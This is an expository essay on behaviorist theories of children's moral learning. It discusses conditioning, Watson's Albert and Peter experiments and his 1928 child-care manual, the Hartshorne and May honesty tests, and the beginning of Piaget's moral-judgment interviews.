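# Behaviorist accounts of children's moral development, from Watson to shard theory

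## What a theory of moral learning must explain, and the terms of conditioning

Behaviorism is the view that psychology should explain behavior by its relations to the environment. Its schools disagree about whether explanations may include inner events. Behaviorist accounts of moral development extend the view to conscience. They hold that a child becomes honest or obedient in roughly the way she comes to fear dogs or learns to tie her shoes, through what happens around her and what follows when she acts. Many American psychologists held some version of this idea for about fifty years in the twentieth century.

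*Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior* (Aronson and Carlsmith, 1963) describes an experiment at the Harvard Preschool that illustrates what a theory of moral learning must explain. A child of about four enters a familiar playroom with a man who has been playing with the children for several weeks. He shows her five toys, including a steam shovel and a battery-powered fire engine, and has her choose between them two at a time until he can rank them by her preference. He puts her second favorite on a table and the others on the floor. He tells her that he has an errand to do, and that she may play with the toys on the floor but not with the one on the table. In the mild version, he adds that he would be annoyed if she did. In the severe version, he says he would be very angry, and would take all his toys home and never come back. Then he leaves and watches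 her through a one-way mirror for ten minutes.

Aronson and Carlsmith used this experiment to study threats, but it can also illustrate what any theory of conscience must explain. Suppose the toy on the table is the fire engine and the girl leaves it alone.

### What counts as having a conscience

Psychologists are interested in her restraint because it may be evidence of internalization, which means coming to follow a standard when nobody is watching and the child expects no sanction. In his encyclopedia article *Moral Development*, the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg distinguished three things that researchers had looked for when they studied internalization: conduct, guilt and judgment.

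The usual laboratory measure of conduct is resistance to temptation, or whether a child left alone breaks the rule. The girl passes that test. But the man has just threatened her, and in the severe version she has good reason to expect a penalty if he finds out, even though nobody is watching. Her ten minutes of restraint could be plain caution. *Children's representations of parents account for multifinality in outcomes of parental control* (2025) describes a more recent procedure that comes closer to the definition. An experimenter invites children of four and a half to win a prize by guessing which stuffed animals lie under some scarves. She asks them, gently but seriously, not to peek and to touch only with the tip of one finger, then leaves them alone for three minutes. Nobody can win without breaking the rules. Observers score whether the child keeps or breaks the rules in each three-second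 interval. The experimenter makes no threat, and the prize gives the children a reason to break the rules.

Good conduct also involves more than leaving forbidden things alone. Kochanska and Aksan (2006), in *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation*, include persisting at a dull task that a child's mother has asked her to do and then left her to do alone. Some researchers ask mothers instead. In *Kindergarten children's attachment security, inhibitory control, and the internalization of rules*, mothers fill out a questionnaire rating, among other things, how rarely their child repeats a forbidden act when no adult is present. Mothers have to infer this, since they are not there to see it.

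We can illustrate guilt by changing the story so that a wheel comes off when the girl picks up the engine. Kohlberg describes guilt as remorse, self-criticism and anxiety after breaking a standard. *The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function* (2026) narrows this to a judgment that one's act, rather than one's whole self, was wrong, and links it to a wish to repair the damage. Researchers have staged such accidents with toddlers, using a toy that the experimenter calls a favorite, and have watched for attempts to mend it and for confessions. Distress alone would not be enough to show guilt, because a child who cries when she hears footsteps in the corridor may only be afraid of punishment. Guilt should trouble her even if she could hide the wheel and nobody would ever know.

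Kochanska and Aksan include guilt that a child only anticipates. Such guilt matters for theory because it could be what stops the girl as she reaches for the engine. Kohlberg observed that psychoanalysts and learning theorists had both assumed that children behave well to avoid feeling guilty.

Testing the remaining criterion, judgment, requires asking the child why she didn't play with the engine. She might say "He would take the toys away" or "It's his, and he asked me not to," and either answer fits the same ten minutes of behavior. Kohlberg used "judgment" to mean the capacity to judge acts by a standard and to justify keeping that standard, to oneself as well as to others. A theory could predict perfectly which children will touch the engine without explaining this capacity.

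Trainers can teach a dog to leave a piece of meat alone. Kohlberg pointed out that nobody finds it useful to speak of the dog's morality, because we assume the dog holds back out of anxiety triggered by cues in the situation, not out of regard for a rule. Much of the dispute over behaviorist accounts is about whether the girl's restraint is the same kind as the dog's, with a longer learning history, or something else.

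### Classical conditioning

In classical conditioning, a neutral stimulus comes to evoke a reaction because it has been paired with another stimulus that already evokes that reaction. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov made the standard demonstrations with dogs. *Rethinking Reinforcement* (Baum, 2012) describes how Pavlov presented tones or visual displays together with food, electric shock or acid in the mouth, and how the tones and displays acquired new effects.

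Suppose that when the girl is two, she reaches for a lamp and her father shouts "No!" A sudden shout makes a small child flinch and cry without any learning, so psychologists call the shout an unconditioned stimulus and the flinch an unconditioned response. At this point the lamp only makes her curious. After several such episodes, the sight of the lamp within reach makes her uneasy. The lamp has become a conditioned stimulus, and her unease is a conditioned response. The word "no", which was at first just a noise to her, now also has some of the shout's effect, even when her father says it quietly. If he goes on saying it quietly and never shouts again, the unease will fade, a process called extinction.

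Two years later a man points at a toy fire engine and tells her that he doesn't want her to play with it. Words she has heard alongside shouting are now paired with the engine, and some of her unease may transfer to it, although nobody has ever shouted at her about a fire engine. This pairing can explain how she feels about the toy, but not yet what she will do.

### The law of effect and operant conditioning

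To explain what a child does, behaviorists turned to operant conditioning, in which the consequences of an act change how often it recurs in similar circumstances. This idea grew out of the law of effect, which the American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed after years of experiments on animals. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) wrote that when an animal does several things in a situation, the acts accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction will, other things being equal, become more firmly connected with that situation, and so more likely when it returns. Discomfort weakens the connection. The stronger the satisfaction or discomfort, the larger the change. Thorndike thought that this law, together with a "law of exercise" about repetition, accounted for all learning, in which he included morals as well as intellect and skill.

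Thorndike defined satisfaction by the animal's behavior, not its feelings. A satisfying state of affairs is one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often works to reach or keep, and an annoying one is something it commonly avoids and abandons. As the psychologist Eliot Hearst explains Thorndike's view, the consequence automatically strengthens or weakens the bond between a situation and a response, and the animal does not come to expect the consequence. Taken strictly, then, the girl has become less inclined to reach, but she is not picturing the man's anger.

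On this account, a consequence has much less effect on an act when it is delayed. Thorndike imagined four boxes in which turning a button opens the door after one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds. A cat would learn to escape from the first box fastest and would almost certainly never learn to escape from the last. He wrote that a shock ten or twenty seconds after an act has little or no effect on it. By this reasoning, a parent who punishes a child at six o'clock for breaking a lamp at noon is punishing whatever the child is doing at six.

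Yet closeness in time is not enough for a consequence to strengthen an act. Baum, a behavior analyst, notes that if a pizza arrives while he is watching television, he does not become more inclined to watch television. He would drop the idea that consequences strengthen acts, and explain the same facts by the activities that important events bring about and by how those events depend on what the animal does. Even if consequences do strengthen acts, a parent faces a difficulty. When the parent smiles at the girl for leaving the lamp alone, she may also be humming and standing on one foot, and timing alone does not determine which of these the smile will strengthen.

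Later behaviorists replaced "satisfaction" with "reinforcer," which means only a consequence that makes the act it follows more frequent. If the girl presses a switch more often after it makes the fire engine roll forward, the rolling is a reinforcer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* stresses that even food counts as a reinforcer, in the original sense of the term, only if presenting it raises the frequency of the response. By the same definition, if a lonely child grabs the lamp more often once her father starts scolding her for it, the scolding has reinforced the grabbing, whatever he intended. The definition has the advantage of being testable, but calling the scolding a reinforcer doesn't explain why she grabs the lamp, since it only repeats that she grabs it more. Taking something unpleasant away can also reinforce an act. If the shouting ends as soon as she lets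 go, she will let go faster next time. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, which people often confuse with punishment.

Punishment has two definitions in the literature. Church (1963) defines it as a procedure in which an aversive stimulus depends on a response. Others define it by its result and count something as punishment only if it makes the act rarer. A shout that doesn't reduce the girl's grabbing is punishment only in the first sense. In his severe threat, the man warns of both usual forms of punishment, adding something unpleasant (his anger) and removing something pleasant (his toys). But he has never punished her, so a conditioning theorist would say his words can work only because similar words have preceded penalties in the past.

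Operant behavior also undergoes extinction. When the engine's battery dies, the girl presses the switch several more times, perhaps loses her temper, and eventually stops. Good behavior should also stop eventually if it is no longer praised. An act that has been reinforced only occasionally usually persists longer without reinforcement than one that has been reinforced every time. This helps parents, who cannot praise every good act.

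### From the lamp to the fire engine

None of this would help the girl in the playroom if she had learned only about lamps. Generalization is the spread of a learned response to situations that resemble the original one. Thorndike called it assimilation or analogy: a new situation may call up whatever response already belongs to "some situation much like it." A toy fire engine looks nothing like a lamp, but the two occasions share an adult, a pointing finger and a certain kind of sentence. If the child's learning has attached to the color of the lampshade, it will not carry over. A moral rule such as "leave other people's things alone" covers objects that look nothing alike, so the account must explain how the child responds to the right resemblance.

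Learning can also stay narrow. Stimulus control is the dependence of an act on cues that were present when it was reinforced or punished. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the textbook case: a hungry rat gets food for pressing a lever when a light is on, and it becomes more likely to press when it is hungry and the light is on. An adult was present every time the girl was scolded for touching the lamp. If she also touched it when she was alone and nothing happened, the adult's presence is a cue for her, as the light is for the rat. We would then expect her to behave well while an adult is in the room and reach for the engine once the adult has gone.

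Discipline usually comes from people who are present, so a child who is good at telling situations apart will learn to show restraint only when those people are there. This is a problem for behaviorist theory, which was meant to explain how children behave when no one is watching. The behaviorist has to show how restraint persists when no disciplinarian is present, even though that presence has been its most reliable cue.

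One resource is secondary reinforcement, in which a stimulus that has regularly accompanied a reinforcer can become a reinforcer itself, as a light does for a pigeon that gets food whenever the light comes on. Smiles and the words "good girl" have accompanied food, play and comfort throughout the child's life, and the American psychologist B. F. Skinner traced the power of approval to such pairings. Baum places smiles and frowns among the events that natural selection has made people respond to, which would mean that some of approval's power is not learned. On either view, a child who has often heard "good girl" can say it to herself when she is alone, and the words may then provide some of the reinforcement that her father's voice used to provide.

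### Three schools

The schools differed on whether a psychologist could appeal to such a silent remark, or to a pang of fear at the sight of the engine.

John B. Watson (1878–1958) wanted psychology to be a "purely objective experimental branch of natural science," with prediction and control as its goal, and he rejected the study of states that people could report only through introspection. He also rejected the law of effect, and Baum quotes him mocking Thorndike's pleasure and displeasure as the work of "kind fairies." Watson built on Pavlov's conditioning instead, most famously in experiments on infants' fears. He would have described the girl by the stimuli in front of her and the reactions, visible or bodily, that they set off.

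Clark Hull (1884–1952) and his followers also spoke of stimulus and response, but they allowed inner states in between, chiefly drives such as hunger, pain and fear. An experimenter can't observe a drive directly but can tie it to a measurable cause, such as hours without food, and a measurable effect, such as vigor of behavior. In Hull's classic theory, a consequence reinforces an act by reducing a drive. His followers could use this to explain the ten minutes in which nothing appears to happen to the girl. If the engine arouses a learned fear, turning away from it lowers the fear, and the relief reinforces turning away even with no adult in the room.

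Skinner (1904–1990), who called his position radical behaviorism, objected to drives in that role. He wrote, in a passage reproduced in Verplanck's *Burrhus F. Skinner*, that a drive "is not the state of a center"; the word merely groups observations together. He accepted that people have thoughts and feelings, but counted them as behavior that takes place inside the skin, subject to the same conditioning as other behavior and equally in need of explanation. He later wrote about ethics on this basis. If the girl thinks "don't touch," the thought may well affect what she does next, as a spoken warning would. But for Skinner the explanation could not stop there, because one would still have to ask who taught her to say it and what had followed when she did.

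## Watson and conditioned emotion, 1913–1934

Watson was the first of the three to try out his ideas on children. He announced his program in a lecture at Columbia University in February 1913, when psychologists knew him mainly for his research on animals. The next seven lectures in the series were about animals, as Moore recounts in *John B. Watson’s Classical S–R Behaviorism* (2017). By 1917 he was publishing on the emotions of infants, which he thought were the raw material of character.

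### Fear, rage and love

Watson held that babies are born with only three emotional reactions. *Studies in Infant Psychology* (Watson and Watson, 1921) describes what sets off each one. He wrote it with Rosalie Rayner, his former student, whom he had married on the last day of 1920. A loud noise or a sudden loss of support produces fear: the baby catches its breath, clutches at the air, shuts its eyes and may cry. Hampering a baby's movements, for instance by holding its arms to its sides, produces rage. Stroking, rocking and patting produce love, which at first means that the baby stops crying and perhaps smiles.

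Watson meant less by these names than we usually do. He wrote in 1917 that he would be willing to call the three reactions X, Y and Z, as Reese notes in *Influences of John B. Watson's Behaviorism on Child Psychology* (2013). "Love" is what a baby does when somebody pats it, and it doesn't yet include any concern for that person.

To show that other fears are learned, Watson tested six or seven babies, aged from about four months to a year, who had never left the hospital where their mothers worked as wet nurses. He showed them a cat, a rabbit, a rat, a dog and a pigeon flapping its wings near their faces. He also lit a small bonfire in front of them in a dark room, and took them to the zoo. None showed fear, and they mostly reached for whatever they saw.

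On this theory, everything else in a person's emotional life comes from conditioning. A nurse who dresses a baby roughly may come to enrage it just by appearing. Acts develop by a slower process that Watson called habit. Week after week, the experimenters brought a candle close to babies who were learning to reach, and let the flame touch their fingers for a moment without burning them badly. The babies needed many such touches before they learned to keep their hands at their sides.

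Watson and Watson believed that "the pattern of the future individual is already laid down" by the end of the second year. They meant whether a child would be timid or stable, and whether it would be prone to tantrums. They did not list honesty or fairness, but their theory does not explain conscience separately from other learned reactions. If conditioning accounts for whatever adults feel beyond the three original reactions, it must also account for unease about doing wrong, and restraint must be a habit like keeping one's hands away from a candle. Watson did not deny heredity altogether but, according to Reese, called it unimportant compared with what an infant has to learn.

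Other psychologists had trouble finding the three reactions. Pratt, Nelson and Sun held down the arms of 66 newborns in 358 trials, and in 58 percent of the trials the babies did not respond at all. Irwin dropped newborns about two feet before catching them, and they startled but almost never cried. Reese objects that several of these investigators changed Watson's procedures, but he accepts the arm-restraint result as a real failure, since Watson had said that restraint would enrage almost any child. Watson conceded in 1930 that the three reactions are "at first quite indefinite." These problems weaken his list more than his larger claim, because conditioning needs only some reaction to start from.

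### Albert and the steel bar

The larger claim had little evidence until Watson and Rayner (1920), in *Conditioned Emotional Reactions*, reported an experiment on one infant, called Albert B. His mother was a wet nurse at a children's hospital, and he had lived there almost from birth. Watson and Rayner chose him partly because he was stolid and rarely cried, so they thought they could do him "relatively little harm." At about nine months he showed no fear of a white rat, a rabbit, a dog, a monkey, masks, cotton wool or burning newspapers. Then one experimenter held his attention while the other stood behind him and struck a hanging four-foot steel bar with a hammer. He burst into tears at the third blow.

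The conditioning began when Albert was eleven months and three days old. Watson and Rayner took the rat from a basket, and just as he touched it they struck the bar behind his head. He jumped and buried his face in the mattress. They did this once more and then waited a week. When he saw the rat again, he hesitated to touch it. They gave him five more pairings of rat and noise that day, seven in all, and then showed him the rat by itself. He began to cry at once and crawled away so fast that they barely caught him at the edge of the table.

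Over the following weeks they tested whether the fear lasted and whether it had spread.

| Object | 11 months 15 days | 11 months 20 days | 1 year 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | Whimpered, crawled away | Leaned away, no crying | Let it approach; drew back when it touched him; later covered his eyes |
| Rabbit | Burst into tears, crawled away | Leaned away, whimpered | No avoidance at first; touched its ear; later cried |
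| Dog | Shrank back, cried when it came near his head | Whimpered, held his hands away | Cried, covered his face |
| Fur coat | Fretted, tried to crawl away | – | Drew back, whimpered; cried after touching it |
| Cotton wool | Kicked it away, avoided touching it | – | – |
| Santa Claus mask | Strong avoidance | – | Slapped at it; cried when his hand was forced onto it |
| Wooden blocks | Played | Played | Played |

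On the first of these days he also refused to play with Watson's hair, though he played happily with the hair of two other observers.

The table makes the fear look more durable than it was. By the second date, Albert's reaction to the rat had weakened so much that Watson and Rayner struck the bar again to "freshen" it. Albert then crawled away from the rat, but he gurgled and cooed as he went. They also struck the bar once while showing him the rabbit and once while showing him the dog, so any later fear of those animals was no longer evidence that his fear had spread from the rat. Later the same day, they carried Albert to a large, bright lecture room. There he showed no sudden fear of the rat at first and reacted only slightly to the rabbit, so they struck the bar once more while showing him the rat. These additions brought the total number of pairings from seven to eleven.

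At the last test, thirty-one days later, much of Albert's distress came only after the experimenters pushed an object against him or placed his hand on it. He also kept putting his thumb in his mouth, which calmed him so completely that they had to pull it out repeatedly to get a reaction.

From this Watson and Rayner concluded that conditioned fears "persist and modify personality throughout life." They attributed the weakening of Albert's fears to his placid temperament and supposed that a less stable child's fears would not have weakened, but an experiment on one child could not test this. They admitted that their belief in indefinite persistence was "possibly not very well grounded." In their retelling a year later, in 1921, Watson and Watson dropped this caution. They left out the session in which they had refreshed the fears, and wrote that such events are "permanently impressed upon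 the growing child."

Nobody found out whether Albert's fears lasted. Watson and Rayner knew a month in advance that he would leave the hospital, but they did not try to remove the fears before he went. Historians still disagree about who he was. Moore thinks he was more likely William Albert Martin, who died in 2007, than another boy, who died at six.

### Critics and failed repetitions

The historian Ben Harris argued in 1979 that the experiment had failed, or at least that psychologists had overstated its results. Reese defends it, pointing out that Watson and Rayner had tested most of the objects beforehand, so Albert served as his own comparison, and that his reactions ranged from strong fear of the rabbit to no fear of the blocks. If he had simply become a more fearful baby, he should have been wary of the blocks as well. This is a good reply, but the blocks were a poor comparison.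 The experimenters gave them to Albert to soothe him and always took them away before striking the bar, so he may have learned that blocks meant no noise was coming. The contrast between his reactions to the animals and to the two observers' hair is better evidence, though it rests on a few moments of play.

Albert seems to have become afraid of the rat and of some other furry things. It is much less clear how far the fear spread, or how long it would have lasted if the loud noise had not been repeated.

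Two later experiments used inanimate objects instead of the rat and produced no conditioning. English (1929) tried to make one of his daughters afraid of an object by pairing it with a loud noise, without success in more than fifty trials. Bregman (1934) paired some objects with a rattle or a short melody and others with an electric cowbell, and the infants did not come to react differently to the two sets. Some psychologists later took these failures as a sign of biological limits on what children can learn to fear. Reese's simpler explanation is that the noise did not frighten English's daughter, as English acknowledged, so there was no fear to transfer. Bregman's cowbell was unpleasant but caused neither fear nor startle, and she gave the infants few training trials.

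Reese is right that neither study refutes Watson and Rayner. But in defending them, he counts only two experiments that ever tried to condition fear in an infant, and only one that succeeded. The successful one, which textbooks repeat, was Watson and Rayner's study of a single child. Other investigators conditioned milder aversions in infants.

### Peter and the rabbit

Watson's theory also implied that people could undo conditioning. Mary Cover Jones investigated this with Watson's advice. In *A Laboratory Study of Fear* (1924), she described Peter, a lively boy of two years and ten months who was afraid of rats, rabbits, fur, feathers and cotton wool. He seemed to her almost like Albert grown older, but nobody had conditioned him in a laboratory, and Jones did not know how his fears had begun.

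She first had Peter play in the laboratory each day with three children who were not afraid of the rabbit, and for part of the time the rabbit was there too. Within seven sessions he went from terror to walking over and patting it while two girls stroked it, and he announced, "I touched him on the end."

Then Peter caught scarlet fever and was away for two months. As he left the hospital, a large dog jumped at him and his nurse, frightening them both. When he came back to the laboratory, his fear of the rabbit had returned in full. Jones tried what she called direct conditioning. She sat Peter in a high chair with food he liked and brought the caged rabbit as close as she could without putting him off eating, then moved it nearer over the following sessions. By the end he was holding the rabbit, playing with it alone and letting it nibble his fingers. He had also lost his fear of cotton,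 feathers and the fur coat, and he was calmer with rats, though Jones had not worked on any of these directly.

Jones's notes make it hard to say how much the food did, though psychologists often describe this as a cure by food. She recorded four sharp improvements in this second phase. The first came when another boy climbed down from his chair to look at the rabbit and Peter followed him. The second and third came on a day when a student assistant was present, a man Peter adored and insisted was his "papa." Jones thought his presence may have made Peter feel generally better. The fourth came when a child sitting nearby held the rabbit, and Peter, who had just cried out that he didn't want it, now wanted it on his lap. Throughout this phase, then, Peter had other children's example and an adult's company as well as the candy, and Jones had no child who got only one of the three.

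Jones also reported how Peter's mother controlled him at home. She would say, "Come in Peter, some one wants to steal you." Jones gave this as one reason the outlook was discouraging, and noted that Peter responded to his mother's erratic discipline with tantrums.

### The manual of 1928

Watson lost his post at Johns Hopkins in 1920 over his affair with Rosalie Rayner and went into advertising, but he kept writing for the public. He and Rayner published *Psychological Care of Infant and Child* in 1928. He meant it to help the serious mother "solve the problem of bringing up a happy child" (quoted in Jensen, *Can Parents Love too Much?*). According to Moore, he also wanted children to be self-sufficient, to cope with the world and to think well of themselves.

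Watson told parents to treat their children as if they were young adults. They were not to hug or kiss them or take them on their laps, though if they must, they could give them one kiss on the forehead at bedtime. In the morning they should shake hands. A child who had done an exceptionally good job of a difficult task could have a pat on the head. Watson promised parents that within a week they would find it easy to be both objective and kind, and would be ashamed of their earlier sentimentality. Reserving the pat on the head for difficult work looks very much like using affection as a reward, although Watson rejected the law of effect.

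Watson based this advice on the theory of conditioned love. *The Unconscious of the Behaviorist*, from the same year, describes a two-year-old only child whose mother has always held, fed, bathed and comforted her. She won't eat, play or go to sleep without her mother. Watson imagined that she would grow up unable to break these "nest habits," marry, spend every moment she could at her mother's house, and lose her husband. On this view, character depends on ordinary routines and on who is present during them. But the woman was one of what Watson called his "hypothetical subjects," and he did not compare children raised with more and less affection.

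The advice was not new either. Fischer's *Fixed schedules and no kissing* describes how the pediatrician L. Emmett Holt had told mothers since 1894 to feed babies and put them to bed by the clock, not to rock them to sleep, and to kiss them, if at all, on the forehead. Jensen traces worries about doting mothers back to the Enlightenment. Watson used his laboratory's authority to support this old suspicion of tenderness, though the laboratory had not studied it. The relevant evidence his circle did have favored affection, since two of Peter's best moments came when he was with a man he loved. Harry Harlow's later work on affection in monkeys made the advice look even worse.

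It is uncertain how many parents followed the manual. Fischer says it sold 100,000 copies within months, but Reese searched for evidence of its sales and found none. Its coauthor, Rosalie Watson, had doubts and wrote in 1930 that she secretly wished her two sons would be "a little weak" about affection, though one of them later recalled that she had mostly kept to the program. Both sons were treated for depression, and the elder eventually killed himself. But they had also attended several boarding schools and lost their mother young, so their lives are not good evidence of the manual's effects.

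Watson later publicly regretted the book, according to an essay by Skinner excerpted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 45*. In another passage the Foundation reproduces, Skinner wrote that the "coldly detached theory of child care" was never a necessary part of Watson's program. That seems right, since the theory that a child comes to love whoever strokes and feeds her doesn't imply that a strong attachment is bad for her.

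### From fear to conscience

The experiments on fear support at most one part of a theory of conscience, the feeling that may hold a child back from misbehaving. The investigators regarded conditioned fears as accidents of upbringing that parents should prevent or psychologists should remove, and never proposed them as a source of good conduct.

Still, the procedure resembled discipline more closely than they suggested. The first two noises came just as Albert's hand touched the rat, which is about when a father shouts "No!" at a child reaching for a lamp. Moore argues that this makes the procedure punishment in the operant sense, because the noise depended on what Albert did. Albert probably learned through both punishment and association, since he stopped reaching for the rat and also cried at the sight of it.

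But a child who keeps a rule has to refrain from an act, which is different from fearing an object, as Albert did. The girl in the playroom is not afraid of the fire engine, which is her second favorite toy. She would presumably start playing with it at once if the man came back and told her to go ahead, whereas telling Albert that he could play with the rat would not have eased his fear.

His fear also spread from one furry thing to others that looked like it, which doesn't explain how a child could learn a rule that covers unlike things. Watson could have answered that words make the connection. He thought that a word comes to produce the same response as the object it names, so a child who had learned to flinch at "naughty" might feel uneasy about anything her parents called naughty. Neither experiment tested this. Jones did listen for changes in what Peter said as his fear faded, but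 heard little beyond an occasional "I like the rabbit."

Watson believed that most fears form before a child can talk, and that people therefore cannot explain them. That might account for a vague reluctance to touch the engine, but it does not explain why a girl can say "It's his, and he asked me not to." She would need to have learned her reason separately from her fear, and Watson had no evidence about how children learn reasons.

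The experiments also do not explain why a child would continue to show restraint after the adult leaves. Albert's fear had weakened within ten days, and it was weaker still in a different room. The babies who learned to keep their hands away from the candle may not be a better model, because a flame hurts a child whether or not anyone is watching, while a scolding depends on an adult being there.

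## Honesty tests and Piaget's interviews, 1928–1932

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne, a specialist in religious education, and the psychologist Mark May studied what children do when they think no adult will find out. They ran the Character Education Inquiry at Teachers College, Columbia University, and published its results in three volumes as *Studies in the Nature of Character* (1928–1930). The first volume, on deceit, covered nearly 11,000 schoolchildren, most of them between eight and sixteen.

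### Measuring cheating

The investigators gave children tests that looked ordinary but made cheating both easy and detectable. Hartshorne and May (1927), in *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, describe two kinds. In one, children had an answer sheet within reach while they took a test or graded their own papers. The investigators could secretly copy the papers before returning them for grading, and so find any answer that a child had changed. The other was a speed test, in which children could add to their scores while they were supposed to be correcting their work. The investigators could compare a child's score with her score under supervision.

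Hartshorne and May also used tests that didn't involve schoolwork. They asked children to shut their eyes and put marks inside small circles, which hardly anyone can do well without peeking. They also handed out boxes of puzzles with coins inside and checked whether the children had returned the coins.

A child who copied answers was only slightly more likely than her classmates to peek or to keep a coin, which suggests that honesty is not a single trait. The correlation between different kinds of test averaged about 0.23, where 1 would mean that two tests ranked the children identically and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. One kind of test could therefore predict only about 5 percent of the variation in another (0.23 squared). Correlations between two versions of the same kind of test were much higher.

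*Moral Development* reports that the children's total scores formed a bell curve, with most children cheating a moderate amount, so they did not divide into a group of cheats and a group of honest children.

The risk of being caught made a large difference. In a study reported by Time, May tested 245 pupils at a public school in Manhattan. When teachers watched so closely that cheating was almost impossible, 3 percent cheated. When the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention, the cheaters passed notes. Children who cheated when it was risky also tended to cheat when it was safe, and Kohlberg inferred from this that the children who did not cheat were acting more from caution than from honesty. That may be true of many of them, but a child who leaves the answer sheet alone even when she sees no danger could be honest or extremely cautious, and the test does not show which.

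Classmates mattered too. One classroom might cheat a great deal while another in the same school, with apparently similar children, cheated very little.

### Knowing the right answer

Hartshorne and May also wanted to know whether children who understood right and wrong behaved better, so they wrote tests of moral knowledge and gave them to many of the same children. In one test, children had to say what to do if a classmate was cheating on an examination. In another, they judged whether the child in each of several very short stories had done right, had done wrong, or had done wrong but could be excused.

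Two of these stories were about cheating. In one, Helen notices that nearly everyone in her class is cheating, so she cheats too. Of the 322 children who said this was wrong, 73 percent had cheated. Of the ten who said Helen was right, only five had cheated. In the other story, John cheats to help his class win a contest. Thirteen of the 14 children who approved had cheated, but so had 72 percent of the 299 who disapproved.

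To find questions that might do better, Hartshorne and May then compared the answers of 25 of the most deceptive children with those of 25 who had not cheated at all, and kept the questions on which the two groups differed most. These questions separated the groups well because they had been chosen to. Recognizing this, Hartshorne and May tried the same questions on the 25 most honest and 25 most dishonest pupils from a new population of 500. This time the difference in moral knowledge was too small to rule out chance, although the two groups differed enormously in how much they cheated. The original honest children had come from a private school with an unusually good moral tone and the dishonest ones from an institution for children from broken homes, so the questions had probably reflected the difference in background.

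The results were different when Hartshorne and May compared whole classrooms. The table gives correlations between three of the knowledge tests and the misuse of answer sheets. A negative correlation means better knowledge went with less cheating.

| Test | Individual children | Classroom averages | Classroom averages, intelligence held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to do in a given situation | −0.18 | −0.80 | −0.73 |
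| Judging the children in short stories | −0.15 | −0.53 | −0.20 |
| Moral vocabulary | −0.15 | −0.51 | −0.05 |

The second column is surprising because the two scores correlated more strongly when averaged by classroom than they did for individual pupils. If pupils had been grouped at random, averaging would not have strengthened the correlation, except by chance. Something must therefore have affected whole classes at once, and Hartshorne and May suggested the teacher, the school or a tradition among the pupils. A good teacher might raise both her pupils' standards and their conduct, although the pupils with the highest standards were not the ones who behaved best. Hartshorne and May thought this kind of improvement could "hardly be regarded as growth in character."

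Their evidence does not fully support that conclusion, and the weak link within individuals is better established. The first row of the table is based on 16 classrooms. In the other two rows, controlling for intelligence removes most of the relation, and for cheating on speed tests the classroom figures were seldom much better than the individual ones.

It may partly reflect what the investigators counted as moral knowledge. In one story, Henry sees a bully hit a little boy and knocks the bully down. Of sixty graduate students in education, 45 percent thought Henry was right and only 13 percent thought he was simply wrong. Hartshorne and May gave full marks for answering "wrong." A high score therefore meant that a child agreed with their ideals or could guess them. Kohlberg added that a child who cheats to look good has the same motive for giving pious answers about cheating.

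### Habits without a conscience

These results suited a theory of habit such as Watson's or Thorndike's, in which learning spreads only between similar situations. Neither theory gives a reason to expect that a child who has learned not to copy in arithmetic will also return a coin, since the two situations have little in common beyond the word "dishonest." Hartshorne and May similarly concluded that honesty is a collection of specific habits rather than a general trait. The effect of risk also fits, as a case of stimulus control by the teacher's presence.

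But the same results were a problem for anyone who hoped to explain conscience by conditioning. Parents and teachers do not have time to train honesty separately for every kind of test, game and coin, so a conditioning theory needs early training to produce something that the child carries into new situations, such as a fear of doing wrong. If that something existed and were strong, the correlations should have been higher. Kohlberg argued that if "Don't cheat" does not predict what a child will do, and the details of the situation do, then saying that she has internalized the rule explains nothing.

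The psychologist Roger Burton reanalyzed the data in *Generality of Honesty Reconsidered* (1963). A single short test is an unreliable measure, and unreliable measures correlate poorly even when they measure the same trait. Burton kept the more reliable tests and found that a single common factor could account for between 35 and 43 percent of the variation among children. If half a dozen tests had nothing in common, the largest factor would account for only about a sixth.

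This is compatible with the low correlations. If any two tests correlate at 0.23, the standard formula for combining tests implies that a child's total on ten of them should correlate at about 0.75 with her total on ten others. Her behavior on twenty occasions can therefore show that she is more honest than another child, even though a single lapse is very weak evidence about her honesty. Burton therefore accepted a modest general tendency toward honesty while agreeing with Hartshorne and May that children do not divide into the honest and the dishonest. He attributed the tendency to learning. Restraint generalizes to similar situations, and it can also generalize to dissimilar ones if the child has learned to put them under the same label.

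Kohlberg accepted the tendency too, but doubted that it was a conscience. He pointed out that honest children also tended to have higher intelligence scores, to attend more steadily to dull tasks, and to choose a larger reward later over a smaller one now. These abilities predicted a child's honesty in one situation about as well as the child's honesty in another did. He concluded that the tests have prudence and self-control in common. Intelligence may also reduce cheating more directly, since a child who knows the answers has less need to copy them. In either case, moral training would not be the main source of the consistency Burton found.

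### The rules of marbles

While Hartshorne and May were scoring children's answers as right or wrong, the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget was asking children to explain theirs. He and seven collaborators published the interviews in 1932 as *Le jugement moral chez l'enfant*, which appeared in English as *The Moral Judgment of the Child*.

Piaget began with marbles because children pass on the rules of the game to one another with little help from adults. He asked boys to teach him to play, and made mistakes so they would correct him. Then he asked where the rules came from, whether people had always played this way, and whether a boy could make up a new rule. Some younger boys said the rules could never change, and that God, the head of state or their own fathers had made them. Older boys said children had invented the rules and could change them if everyone agreed.

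The little boys who thought the rules were sacred hardly followed them. Each played more or less as he liked, and two boys could finish a game both believing they had won. From about seven or eight, boys tried to play by common rules, and by eleven or twelve they knew the rules in great detail and kept to them. Hartshorne and May had also found that what children say about rules is a poor guide to what they do, but Piaget thought the mismatch followed a pattern. He believed that a young child treats a rule as a fact about the world, like a law of physics, and does not yet see it as something players use to get along.

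### Fifteen cups and one cup

Piaget's best-known stories are about broken cups. In the first, John is in his room when his family calls him to dinner. A chair behind the dining-room door, where he cannot see it, holds a tray of fifteen cups. He opens the door, knocks over the tray and breaks all the cups. In the second, Henry tries to take some jam from a cupboard while his mother is out. He climbs on a chair but can't reach the jam, and he knocks down one cup, which breaks. Piaget asked children whether the two boys were equally guilty, and if not, which was naughtier and why.

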